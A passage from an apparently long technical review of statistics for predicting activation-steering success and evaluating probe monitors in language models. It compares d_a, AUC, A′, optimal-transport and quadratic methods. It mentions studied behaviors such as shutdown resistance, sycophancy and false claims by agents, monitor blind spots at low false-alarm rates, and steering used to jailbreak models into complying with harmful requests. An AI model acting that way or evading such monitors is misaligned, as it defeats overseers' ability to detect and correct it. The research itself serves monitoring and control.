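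The artificial data also satisfy the assumptions of the simplest signal detection model, because the multiples of v₀ come from normal distributions with the same spread in both groups. The test therefore cannot show how a standardized distance behaves when one group has a wider spread or splits into clusters.

### Choosing a layer

Hundia and colleagues used d_a to rank layers in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B for five behaviors: myopic reward, corrigibility, hallucination (here, going along with a false premise), survival instinct (resisting shutdown) and sycophancy. Each behavior had 300 questions for training, 50 for validation and 50 for the final test. They computed d_a at layers 10 to 31 and compared the highest-ranked layers with the best layer found by a full search over all 22.

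Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the shortcut recovers:

(accuracy at the selected layer − accuracy without steering) / (accuracy at the best layer − accuracy without steering)

The layer with the highest d_a recovered a median of 83% across the 15 combinations of model and behavior. Trying the top three layers and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy raised the median to 97%. The median loss in accuracy relative to the best layer was 0.04 when using only the top layer and 0.02 when choosing among the top three, or two questions and one question out of the 50 in the test set.

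Some failures don't show in the medians. Applying the formula to the published accuracies shows that the top layer recovered the whole improvement in five of the 15 cases, including survival instinct in both Llama and Qwen. For hallucination in Llama, it recovered only 27%, raising accuracy from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80. Even the top three layers reached only 0.66. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the top layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, though the best layer reached only 0.88.

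Hallucination is a difficult case for this view. Its groups separated well, with a d_a between 5 and 6, but in all three models the layer where they separated most was well short of the best layer for steering.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that doesn't use d_a. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for multiple-choice questions were almost all between 11 and 18. Always steering at layer 14 might have worked nearly as well without computing d_a, and trying any three layers in that range would also have given a researcher three chances to find a good one. Hundia and colleagues compared d_a only with the full search, so their experiment does not show how much of the recovery is due to d_a.

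The same results do support using d_a to choose a behavior. Three behaviors had a maximum d_a of at least 5 in every model, and steering at the best layer raised their accuracy by an average of 0.48. For survival instinct and sycophancy, whose maximum d_a was between 1.7 and 2.5, the average gain was 0.20. Some of this difference reflects high starting accuracy, which left Llama little room to improve on sycophancy. Still, the pattern in these three newer models matches Braun's.

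### From answer letters to free text

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written response has no single obvious token at which to record an activation, and Hundia and colleagues found that the choice of where to record it makes a large difference. They generated contrasting responses by instructing each model to show a behavior or its opposite, and used 128 pairs for training. They tried three ways of getting activations from each pair: averaging over all the response tokens, taking only the last response token, and taking the last prompt token.

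GPT-4o-mini scored the steered responses for the behavior and, separately, for fluency, because strong steering can produce nonsense that still earns a high behavior score. One response steered toward corrigibility broke down into repeating the same question and still received 3 on a scale from −5 to 5. Hundia and colleagues therefore excluded any setting at which more than three of the 32 responses were not fluent.

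| Setting | Activation used | Highest d_a | Recovered by top layer | Recovered by best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 10.0 | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the response | 6.9 | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last token of the prompt | 29.3 | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | Last token of the response | 4.0 | 33% | 90% |

Averaging activations over the response, the most common method, worked about as well as using the answer letter in multiple choice. Using the last token of the response worked much worse. For hallucination in Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest d_a did not improve on the unsteered score of 0.24, while steering at the best layer reached 0.74. In Qwen, d_a was highest in layers 24 to 30 for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, but the best layers for steering were between 14 and 18. The median of 90% for the top three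 layers therefore depends heavily on the other two models.

A high d_a did not guarantee a good choice of layer either. Activations from the end of the prompt had by far the highest values, probably because the instruction to show the behavior or its opposite was still in the text. Yet choosing the layer with the highest d_a worked less well with these activations than with averaged ones. For hallucination in Llama, that layer scored 0.44, while the best layer scored 0.97. When every layer separates the groups almost perfectly, the remaining differences in d_a may have little to do with steering.

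The three methods ranked in the same order by highest d_a as by average steering score at the best layer, which was 0.95 for the last token of the prompt, 0.89 for the averaged response and 0.71 for the last token of the response. That is only three points, but it agrees with the results for behaviors. d_a seems more dependable for judging whether steering can work than for finding the exact layer.

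### Checking individual outputs

If the κ axis represents the behavior, a single activation's position on it should also be informative. Braun suggested reading a positive κ as a sign that the model's internal state leans toward the behavior. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues first tested this idea on Gemma-2-9B-IT in *Predictable Steering*, and the later study extended the test to all three models.

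The researcher first steers the model at the layer with the highest d_a and records its answer. The model then processes the question and that answer again without steering, and the researcher checks whether κ is above zero. Hundia and colleagues measured how well the sign of κ matched whether the answer showed the behavior, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

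On multiple-choice questions, agreement depended sharply on d_a. It was between 0.92 and 1.00 in every model for the three behaviors with a maximum d_a of at least 5, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. The separation for those three behaviors therefore extended beyond the training questions. However, the check happens after the model has answered, so it cannot identify anti-steerable examples in advance.

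In free text the relationship did not hold. Agreement was near chance for most behaviors and models, and in many of the apparent successes every steered response showed the behavior, so κ was uninformative. Activations from the end of the prompt also failed, despite their very high d_a. Hundia and colleagues attribute this to training on activations from before the response and testing on activations from the response itself. A standardized distance describes the kind of activation it was computed from and may not apply at another position in the text.

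### Prediction without a known cause

All of these studies used difference-in-means vectors. Braun expects the findings to extend to other methods that add a constant vector, but is unsure about methods that transform activations with a matrix. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions and did not check whether steering damaged the model's fluency. Hundia and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets were small, with 32 examples per behavior in free text, and that they used only one model as judge.

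Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their evidence is correlational, as does Braun. Braun favors the explanation that some behaviors have a coherent linear representation in the model, which both separates the activations and makes steering work. Testing this directly would require changing how a model represents a behavior and measuring the effect on steering. Braun considers this infeasible at present because nobody can identify the true representation.

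A researcher choosing among existing behaviors can use a good predictor without knowing why it works, but the reason matters more to someone who hopes to improve steering by finding examples that separate better. Braun's experiments with prompt types give a reason for caution about that hope. Adding instructions made the differences between paired activations agree much more closely, so that on most datasets ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full sample. Closer agreement went with better steering and higher d_a across behaviors, but it brought no clear improvement across prompt types. Other researchers have also found directions that separate a concept well but do little to control it.

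## The view that separability should be measured by rank

Researchers who monitor language models rather than steer them mostly report AUC. They use probes, small classifiers that score an activation for some property, such as deception. They usually choose AUC because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the property is. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives both reasons for using it to compare layers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, gives the second reason for using it across models with different error rates.

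These are good reasons to prefer AUC to accuracy, but d_a has the same two advantages, since it uses each group's own mean and standard deviation. If the scores are normal, AUC and d_a also rank behaviors in the same order, because AUC = Φ(d_a/√2). The case for AUC over d_a therefore depends on the scores not being normal.

### Counting pairs

To compute AUC directly, compare every positive score with every negative one and take the share of pairs in which the positive score is higher, counting ties as half. A quicker way is to sort all the scores from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the positives. If n₊ and n₋ are the group sizes and R₊ is the sum of the positive ranks, then

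AUC = (R₊ − n₊(n₊ + 1)/2) / (n₊n₋)

Suppose three positives have ranks 3, 5 and 6 among six scores. Their ranks add up to 14, so AUC is (14 − 6)/9, or 0.89. The positive has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one positive and one negative.

The calculation uses no means, standard deviations or density curves, so it works for distributions of any shape. AUC also does not change under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. For example, converting a probe's output between probability and log odds changes d_a but not AUC.

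This invariance makes AUC less informative about steering. Adding λv moves every projected score κ by the same distance, so the number of scores that cross a given boundary depends partly on the spacing between them, which AUC does not measure.

### A few extreme scores

AUC also changes little when a few scores are extreme. For example, two groups of scores might be normally distributed with means of −1.5 and +1.5 and standard deviations of 1, except that 2% of each group comes from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 20. With 250 scores per group, about five in each would come from the wider distribution.

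| | No extreme scores | 2% extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each group | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| d_a | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.966 |

The variance of each group rises to 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 400 = 8.98, so the standard deviation triples and d_a falls by two thirds. AUC changes so little because 96% of the positive-negative pairs contain no extreme score. Those pairs are still in the right order 98.3% of the time, and the rest a little more than half the time. With 250 positives, changing a single positive score can move AUC by at most 0.004, however extreme the score is, but d_a has no such limit.

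Extreme scores can make d_a and AUC rank two behaviors in opposite orders. A behavior with normal scores and a d_a of 2 has an AUC of 0.92. It is twice as separable as the behavior with extreme scores by d_a, but less separable by AUC. AUC describes most of the examples better here, since 98% of the scores in each group are unchanged.

However, ranking the scores to compute an AUC does not make the steering vector that produced them robust to outliers. The vector is a difference between two means, so a few extreme activations can skew it before the scores are ranked.

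### A′ is a different measure

Psychologists who have only one hit rate H and one false-alarm rate F often estimate the area under the curve with an index called A′. When H is at least F,

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A′ relies on an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve, because one point cannot determine a whole curve. Its inventors and many later users nonetheless described it as nonparametric. A′ implies symmetric ROC curves, and therefore two distributions of equal spread. These resemble logistic distributions at low sensitivity and rectangular ones at high sensitivity.

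The three hypothetical datasets with different spreads all have an AUC of 0.92. At a 1% false-alarm rate, A′ is 0.83 when the spreads are equal, 0.93 when the positives are more spread out, and 0.59 when the negatives are. Even with equal spreads, moving the cutoff to the midpoint raises A′ to 0.91. Collecting more data would not remove these errors. A researcher who has the projected scores can compute the whole ROC curve and does not need A′.

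### Sampling error

Ranks also make it easy to test whether there is any separation at all. If the scores are independent of the labels, every way of assigning the labels to the ranks is equally likely. AUC then has a mean of 0.5, and for continuous scores of any shape its variance is

Var(AUC) = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋)

With 250 examples per group, the standard error of the AUC is 0.026, so an AUC above about 0.55 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 per group, the standard error rises to 0.058, which puts an AUC of 0.55 less than one standard error above chance. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who gets an AUC of 0.55 from a hundred sentences and cannot tell whether the model lacks the bias or the sample is too small to show it.

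The formula applies to a direction chosen before seeing the test data. Hai and Li instead used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on most of the data and scores the remainder. When they ran the whole procedure on pure noise, the standard error was 1.20 to 1.31 times the formula's value, so they used a multiplier of 1.4 to be safe. Contrastive pairs also violate the formula's assumption of independent scores. The true standard error is smaller than the formula gives if the two scores in a pair tend to rise and fall together, and larger if they tend to move in opposite directions.

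A test based on ranks does not assume that the scores are normal. When they are normal, it needs only about 5% more examples than a test based on means to reach the same statistical power.

### When every layer scores 1.000

For steering, the most serious objection to AUC is that it stops distinguishing between behaviors once they separate well, which led Braun to prefer d_a. A d_a of 4 gives an AUC of 0.998, and a d_a of 8 gives one that rounds to 1.000.

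Hai and Li found this problem in practice. They tested six models on sentences that differed only in a word for gender, race, religion or age. In every case, the groups were at least 8 standard deviations apart along the best linear direction, and AUC was about 1.0. They conclude that such a score cannot rank models.

Making the test harder helps only up to a point. Hai and Li mixed in neutral sentences with random labels, which lowers the highest AUC any probe can reach. When 30% of the sentences carry a real marker, their formula gives an AUC of 0.722 for a separation of 4, 0.754 for a separation of 8 and 0.755 for a separation of 40. The harder test therefore distinguishes a separation of 4 from 8, but not 8 from 40.

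When AUC saturates, the choice of layer can become arbitrary. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of three models to tell true answers from false ones. On three natural-language benchmarks, the best layer for Llama-3.1-8B was between 13 and 17 out of 32. On a synthetic benchmark, several late layers reached an AUC of 1.000, and the selected layer was the last one, a choice Aiersilan describes as arbitrary. Each test set had only 80 examples, so the difference between an AUC of 0.997 and one of 0.998 amounts to one or two pairs of true and false answers in a typical split.

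The same thing can happen when choosing a direction. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), every setting of a probe's regularization, which limits how closely it fits the training data, reached a cross-validated AUC of about 1 with 100 examples per class, so the rule for breaking ties determined the probe. Choosing the strongest regularization gave a direction almost identical to the difference in means, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. The choice of direction can matter on other data. In a separate comparison with 2,000 training examples, a learned direction had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.741 for the difference in means.

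A supporter of AUC could use d_a only to break ties in AUC. That works only if the extra margin that d_a measures is relevant to steering, and Hundia and colleagues' end-of-prompt results make that doubtful.

### The same AUC with different recall

AUC averages over all cutoffs, but a monitor uses a single cutoff, which often has to be strict. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. Their probes had a mean AUC above 0.91 on six test datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe had a hit rate (called recall in the monitoring literature) of only 43%.

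The equal-variance model predicts how much recall to expect from a given AUC. Substituting d′ = √2 · z(AUC) into the formula for the hit rate gives

predicted recall = Φ(√2 · z(AUC) + z(F))

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports the numbers needed to test this prediction. On one of its benchmarks, from McKenzie and colleagues, Gao's activation probe has an AUC of 0.945 and a recall of 50% at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Gao set the threshold cautiously, and the actual false-alarm rate on the test set was 0.99%. The equal-variance prediction for that rate is a recall of 47%, close to what Gao observed. The prediction for a 5% rate is 73%, so using the target rate instead of the actual one would make the probe seem to fall well short.

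Another of Gao's evaluations tests a probe that predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. On requests outside the training data, the probe had almost the same AUC, 0.942. At its false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the prediction is that the probe should catch 55% of refusals, but it caught 71%. The published rates imply only seven false alarms among 389 requests that the model did not refuse, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.7%. That would raise the prediction to 67%, which accounts for much of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

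The table below adds two other evaluations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) projects activations onto a single direction, as steering researchers do. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) detect invented names, dates and citations, and also test their probes on wrong answers to math problems. Some of their probes include LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model.

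| Probe | AUC | False-alarm rate | Predicted recall | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, high-stakes prompts | 0.945 | 1.0% | 47% | 50% |
| Same probe, looser threshold | 0.945 | 2.0% | 58% | 65% |
| Gao, refusals | 0.942 | 1.8% | 55% | 71% |
| Same probe, looser threshold | 0.942 | 6.4% | 76% | 77% |
| Harmful intent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, LDA direction | 0.975 | 1% | 67% | 65% |
| Harmful intent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, another trained direction | 0.988 | 1% | 81% | 83% |
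| Obeso and colleagues, invented entities, Llama 8B, linear | 0.854 | 10% | 58% | 59% |
| Obeso and colleagues, math errors, Llama 70B, linear | 0.864 | 10% | 61% | 69% |
| Obeso and colleagues, math errors, Llama 70B, LoRA | 0.875 | 10% | 64% | 65% |

Most of the predictions are within a few percentage points, so the equal-variance model is often a fair guide. The largest errors are all underestimates, as one would expect if the positives had a wider spread than the negatives.

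A probe can also catch far fewer cases at a low false-alarm rate than its AUC predicts. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents that had an AUC of 0.979. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the equal-variance prediction is that it would catch 71% of cases, but it caught only 19%. At 5% it caught every case. The comparison is rough, because there were only 37 positives and the researchers counted false alarms per turn but recall per trajectory (a whole run of the agent). The difference in units probably doesn't explain the shortfall. A trajectory with several turns has several chances of a false alarm, so its false-alarm rate would usually be above 1%, which would raise the prediction above 71%.

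Small differences in AUC can also correspond to large differences in recall. In the harmful-intent experiment, changing the direction raised AUC by only 0.013 but raised recall from 65% to 83%. With the LDA direction, the highest-scoring harmless prompts overlapped the harmful ones, and those few prompts determined the 1% threshold. They have little effect on AUC because they appear in only a small share of all pairs.

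AUC and recall usually rank probes in the same order. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same order by both measures, with wider gaps in recall. But in the math results of Obeso and colleagues, the LoRA probe had the higher AUC and the linear probe had the higher recall. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, where Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on up to ten positive examples. Adding many more negative examples raised the average AUC on text messages, which were absent from training, by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031.

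This objection matters less for steering than saturation does. A steering vector shifts every activation, including those far from any strict threshold, so a researcher choosing a behavior to steer has no particular reason to care about the top 1% of negative scores. The designer of a monitor has reason to care about them but can still use ranks, because recall at a fixed false-alarm rate and partial AUC (the area under the strict end of the ROC curve) depend only on the order of the scores. When Gao trained a refusal probe to maximize partial AUC up to a 10% false-alarm rate, its ordinary AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt with a 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

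Measuring recall at a low false-alarm rate takes more data than measuring AUC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for datasets with fewer than 100 negatives, where a single false alarm would exceed that rate. Gao's formula for setting a threshold with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent negatives to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, and 299 to limit it to 1%. Braun used 250 pairs per behavior, which would be enough for the 5% limit but not the 1% limit.

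## The view that spread and clusters must be modelled

Neither d_a nor AUC shows which group of activations is more spread out, or whether a group consists of several clusters. Some researchers think this information matters a great deal for steering, because adding a vector moves a group of activations without changing its shape. If the two groups have different shapes, no single vector can make one match the other.

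### The transport argument

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For steering, movement is measured as the average squared distance that a map shifts an activation. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) use optimal transport in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* to work out what difference-in-means steering assumes.

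Suppose the negative activations are Gaussian with mean m₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the positive ones are Gaussian with mean m₂ and covariance Σ₂. Consider maps of the form

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁)

Such a map takes an activation's offset from the negative mean, transforms it with the matrix A, and adds the result to the positive mean. The mapped activations have the right mean whatever A is. Their covariance is AΣ₁Aᵀ, so A must satisfy AΣ₁Aᵀ = Σ₂. Many matrices do, and the cheapest is the only positive definite one, which stretches or shrinks the offsets along perpendicular axes:

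A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map reduces to

T(x) = x + (m₂ − m₁)

This is difference-in-means steering at λ = 1. According to this argument, equal covariance is an assumption of both the steering method and the d′ that researchers use to predict its success.

On the κ axis, A is the single number σ₊/σ₋, and the map is T(κ) = 1 + (σ₊/σ₋)(κ + 1). In the earlier dataset with wide negatives, the standard deviations are 1.32 for the negatives and 0.5 for the positives. A negative activation at κ = −3 is 2 below the negative mean. Adding the steering vector moves it to −1, which is still on the negative side. The transport map shrinks the offset from −2 to −0.76 and moves the activation to 0.24.

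For the three earlier datasets, all with a d_a of 2, the table shows how many negatives remain below the midpoint after each kind of steering.

| | Equal spread | Wide positives | Wide negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (negative, positive) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.32 | 1.32, 0.5 |
| Below the midpoint after adding the vector | 16% | 2% | 22% |
| Below the midpoint after the transport map | 16% | 22% | 2% |

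If the midpoint decides the model's answer, d_a is missing something that matters for steering.

It is less clear that the transport map is the right remedy. When the positives are more spread out than the negatives, the map stretches the negatives to match, and far more of them end up on the wrong side. The map reproduces the whole positive distribution, including its low scores, but someone who steers a model usually wants to change as many answers as possible. When the negatives are more spread out, a stronger constant shift also works, since λ = 1.82 leaves only 2% below the midpoint, but some activations overshoot. One that starts two standard deviations above the negative mean would land at κ = 5.3, more than eight standard deviations above the positive mean, where the model might not produce fluent text.

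Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) had already derived both the affine map and the constant shift in the steering paper *Representation Surgery*, without assuming that activations are Gaussian. They looked for the affine function that changes the source activations least. If only the means have to match, that function adds the difference in means, whatever the covariances are. The matrix A is needed only if the covariances have to match too. Difference-in-means steering therefore assumes equal covariance only if it is meant to reproduce the spread of the positive group.

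If two groups' activations have the same mean, a linear classifier trained with a standard loss cannot learn to tell them apart. Later layers of a language model are not linear and could still respond to differences in spread, so experiments are needed to show whether matching the spread helps. Singh and colleagues steered representations of men's biographies toward those of women's and then trained a classifier to predict the person's profession. With Llama 2 7B, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized the right profession was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 with the constant shift, which matches only the means, and 0.085 with the affine map, which also matches the spread. In a similar test on tweets in two dialects, the two methods reduced bias about equally.

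They also tried to make GPT-2 Large produce less toxic text. The toxicity rate fell from 25% to 16% with the constant shift and to 9% with the affine map. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text lower probability, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with the map. Some of the affine map's advantage may therefore come from a stronger intervention.

### Quadratic probes

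A steering vector that depends on the activation can also come from a curved probe. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, score each activation with

f(x) = xᵀWx + wᵀx + b

and push it in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is 2Wx + w. In a linear probe W is zero, so every activation gets the same push. If both groups are Gaussian, the best quadratic probe gives the push

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)

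This combines a pull toward the positive group's mean with a push away from the negative group's mean. Each is stronger in directions where that group varies little.

When the covariances are equal, the terms in x cancel and leave the constant vector Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This is the LDA direction, which generally differs from the difference in means. The two directions are guaranteed to agree only if the activations vary equally in every direction. The probe argument therefore requires a stronger assumption to justify difference-in-means steering than the transport argument does.

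On the κ axis, the push is (1 − κ)/σ₊² + (1 + κ)/σ₋². With wide negatives, the push behaves sensibly, getting weaker as κ rises, from 14.9 at κ = −3 to 8 at κ = −1 and 1.1 at κ = 1. With wide positives, the push turns negative below κ = −1.33, because lowering a score further makes it more likely to have come from the wider positive group. A quarter of the negatives lie in that region, and steering would move them away from the positive mean, so the direction that most improves a classifier's score is not always sensible for steering.

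Zhu and Khalili tested a simple version, in which W is built from one pair of directions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The quadratic probe scored 20.4% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 18.8% for the difference in means, and 20.7% on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 16.4%. For sycophancy, the quadratic probe raised their measure of the model's preference for the target answer by 0.032, while the difference in means raised it by 0.007. For corrigibility, the difference in means did slightly better, with 0.390 compared with 0.382.

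To find the source of the gain, they replaced the varying push with its average over the training data. The TruthfulQA score on Llama-2-7B fell from 20.4% to 13.5%, so the benefit came from adapting the push to each activation. But the averaged push did much worse than the difference in means, so part of the improvement from adapting only made up that deficit.

The quadratic probe classified harmful and harmless prompts with between 88.9% and 94.7% accuracy, depending on the complexity of W, and a linear probe reached 92.9%, so the quadratic probe was not clearly better. If the two groups had very different covariances that the probe could estimate well, a curved boundary should have helped more.

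### Features that differ only in variance

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, argue that a difference in spread can be useful for steering even when the means are equal and d_a is zero. They model an activation as a sum of many features, each with its own direction, and allow a feature to have the same mean in both groups but different variances.

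The method turns a difference in variance into a difference in means. It multiplies each activation by a random matrix, typically producing 8,192 numbers, and then applies a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Suppose one of these numbers has a mean of zero in both groups and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.32. If the function multiplies negative values by 0.7, they no longer fully cancel the positive values, and the means rise to 0.06 and 0.16. The increase is larger in the second group because its values are more spread out. The method adds a difference-in-means vector in this larger space and then maps the result back.

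The theorem behind the method guarantees an extra signal only when the total difference in variance is large relative to the difference in means, which is when a constant vector captures the least signal. The total can also hide real differences, since features that vary more in the positive group can cancel out features that vary more in the negative group.

Pham and colleagues compared their method with Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma-2-9B-IT, using 50 multiple-choice questions per behavior. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, at the best of two steering strengths in each direction.

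| Behavior | No steering | Lowered by constant vector | Lowered by their method | Raised by constant vector | Raised by their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Myopic reward | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
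| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The method suppressed behaviors better, with an average probability of 0.14 compared with 0.23 for the other method. Both methods averaged 0.62 when raising behaviors, because the method's small gains on five behaviors offset its large loss on myopic reward. On TruthfulQA, the method beat a sequential form of difference-in-means steering by less than two percentage points when both steered every token. The test had only about 40 questions, so one answer changed the score by about 2.5 points.

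These gains could have a cause other than differences in variance. The leaky ReLU also makes the final push depend on the activation, which could help even if the groups had equal variances.

### Clusters within a group

A group can also have a wide spread because it contains several kinds of example. Suppose that half the questions in a dataset are about money and half are about health. Showing the behavior raises the activation along some direction by 3 on the money questions and lowers it by 1 on the health questions. The average difference is +1, so a constant vector based on that average moves activations on the health questions the wrong way. This is one possible explanation for anti-steerable examples, and it fits the two clusters of slopes that Tan and colleagues found for myopic reward.

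Abdullaev and colleagues' method, CHaRS, gives each kind of example its own shift. It divides the source activations into K clusters and the target activations into another K, then matches the clusters using optimal transport. Each matched pair gives a vector from the source cluster's mean to the target cluster's mean. To steer an activation, CHaRS averages these vectors, giving more weight to those whose source clusters are closer to the activation. With K = 1, CHaRS is ordinary difference-in-means steering.

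The comparison between CHaRS and a constant vector uses a jailbreaking test, which measures how often steering makes a model comply with harmful requests. CHaRS succeeded more often in all seven models, by one to seven requests out of 104. In Gemma2-9B, for example, its success rate was 98%, compared with 91% for the constant vector. For at least two of the models, the published result is the best from a sweep over K from 1 to 15. Performance had no clear relationship to K, so part of the gain could come from picking the value of K that scored best by chance.

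The improvement is larger for toxicity, even though the baseline there is stronger: Linear-AcT already applies an affine map instead of a constant vector. On Llama 3 8B, a classifier labeled 4.8% of responses toxic without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with CHaRS. A language model judge gave higher rates of 14.6%, 7.7% and 4.8%, respectively. CHaRS also reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly higher with CHaRS in all three models. Since CHaRS uses only constant shifts between clusters, these results suggest that allowing for clusters can help more than allowing for unequal spread.

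Matching the clusters badly is worse than ignoring them. With five clusters in Qwen2.5-7B, optimal transport gave a success rate of 95% on the jailbreaking test, compared with 91% for a single vector. Matching each cluster to its nearest neighbor gave 77%, and matching every cluster equally to all the others gave 42%.

Abdullaev and colleagues describe ten clusters of harmful requests in Gemma2-9B by subject, such as fraud planning or misinformation, but the clusters may partly reflect the kind of text requested rather than the form of harm. The sample requests in the fraud cluster all begin with "Outline", and those in the misinformation cluster all begin with "Write".

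A straight shift can miss curves as well as clusters. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that activations lie on curved surfaces, so adding a vector can push them off the surface. They learned a compressed map of the activations and compared distances along the learned surface with straight-line distances on the map. The ratios differed from 1, which they take as evidence against a linear geometry. However, a flat surface would also give a ratio of 2 if the map were drawn at half size. In their more direct tests on synthetic data, curved steering stayed closer to the surface than a straight shift did, especially when curvature was high.

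### When only a fraction carries the concept

Some examples in a dataset may not carry the concept. A collection of dishonest answers, for instance, might include many honest mistakes. Hai and Li derived the highest AUC a probe can reach when only a fraction α of each group carries the concept.

In their model, the marked positives and marked negatives are s standard deviations apart along the best linear direction. The unmarked examples in both groups are centered halfway between them, and all the distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance. Now draw one positive and one negative at random:

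- With probability α², both are marked and their means are s apart.
- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked and the means are s/2 apart.
- With probability (1 − α)², neither is marked and the order is a coin flip.

Applying the normal formula for AUC to each case and adding up gives

AUC(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

With s = 8 and α = 0.3, the three terms are 0.090, 0.419 and 0.245, which add up to the earlier figure of 0.754. Under these assumptions a nonlinear probe can't do better, because the unmarked examples contain no extra information for it to recover and a higher score along the best linear direction is always stronger evidence for the positive group.

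Using d_a instead of AUC doesn't solve the problem. Along the same direction,

d_a = αs / √(1 + α(1 − α)s²/4)

which is 1.15 in this example and cannot exceed 1.31 however large s becomes. The same d_a of 1.15 could come from two groups that overlap heavily even though every example carries the concept. The distinction matters for steering. In the diluted dataset, the difference in means is only 30% as long as the difference between marked examples, so steering at λ = 1 moves a marked negative less than a third of the way. A researcher might give up on the behavior because of its low d_a when cleaner examples or a larger λ would be enough.

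Dilution can also produce unequal spread. Suppose every negative example is unmarked, while half the positives are marked and have a mean 4 standard deviations higher than the unmarked examples. The positive group then has 2.2 times the standard deviation of the negative group, although each cluster within it has the same standard deviation as the negatives.

Hai and Li tested their formula on the same sentences and six models as before: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the 24 combinations of model and social category, they estimated s from fully marked sentences, using cross-fitting to avoid inflating the estimate. They then predicted the AUC at nine values of α without fitting anything to those results. The median of the average errors was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048. At α = 0.3, the observed AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted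 0.755. A shortfall is expected because the formula gives a maximum and the probes were trained on at most 300 sentences.

These results support the effect of dilution much more than they support the Gaussian assumption. The estimates of s were between 8 and 40, and in that range the formula is almost exactly ½ + α(2 − α)/2. This expression holds for distributions of any shape, as long as marked positives always score above unmarked examples and marked negatives always score below them. The tests also used carefully matched templates, and the separation for gender in Qwen fell from 8.3 to 2.8 when a language model paraphrased the sentences.

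### The cost of estimating more

The main objection to richer models is that researchers rarely have enough data to fit them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A matrix estimated from 250 examples describes variation in at most 249 directions, so it has no inverse. Both the transport map and the quadratic push need that inverse.

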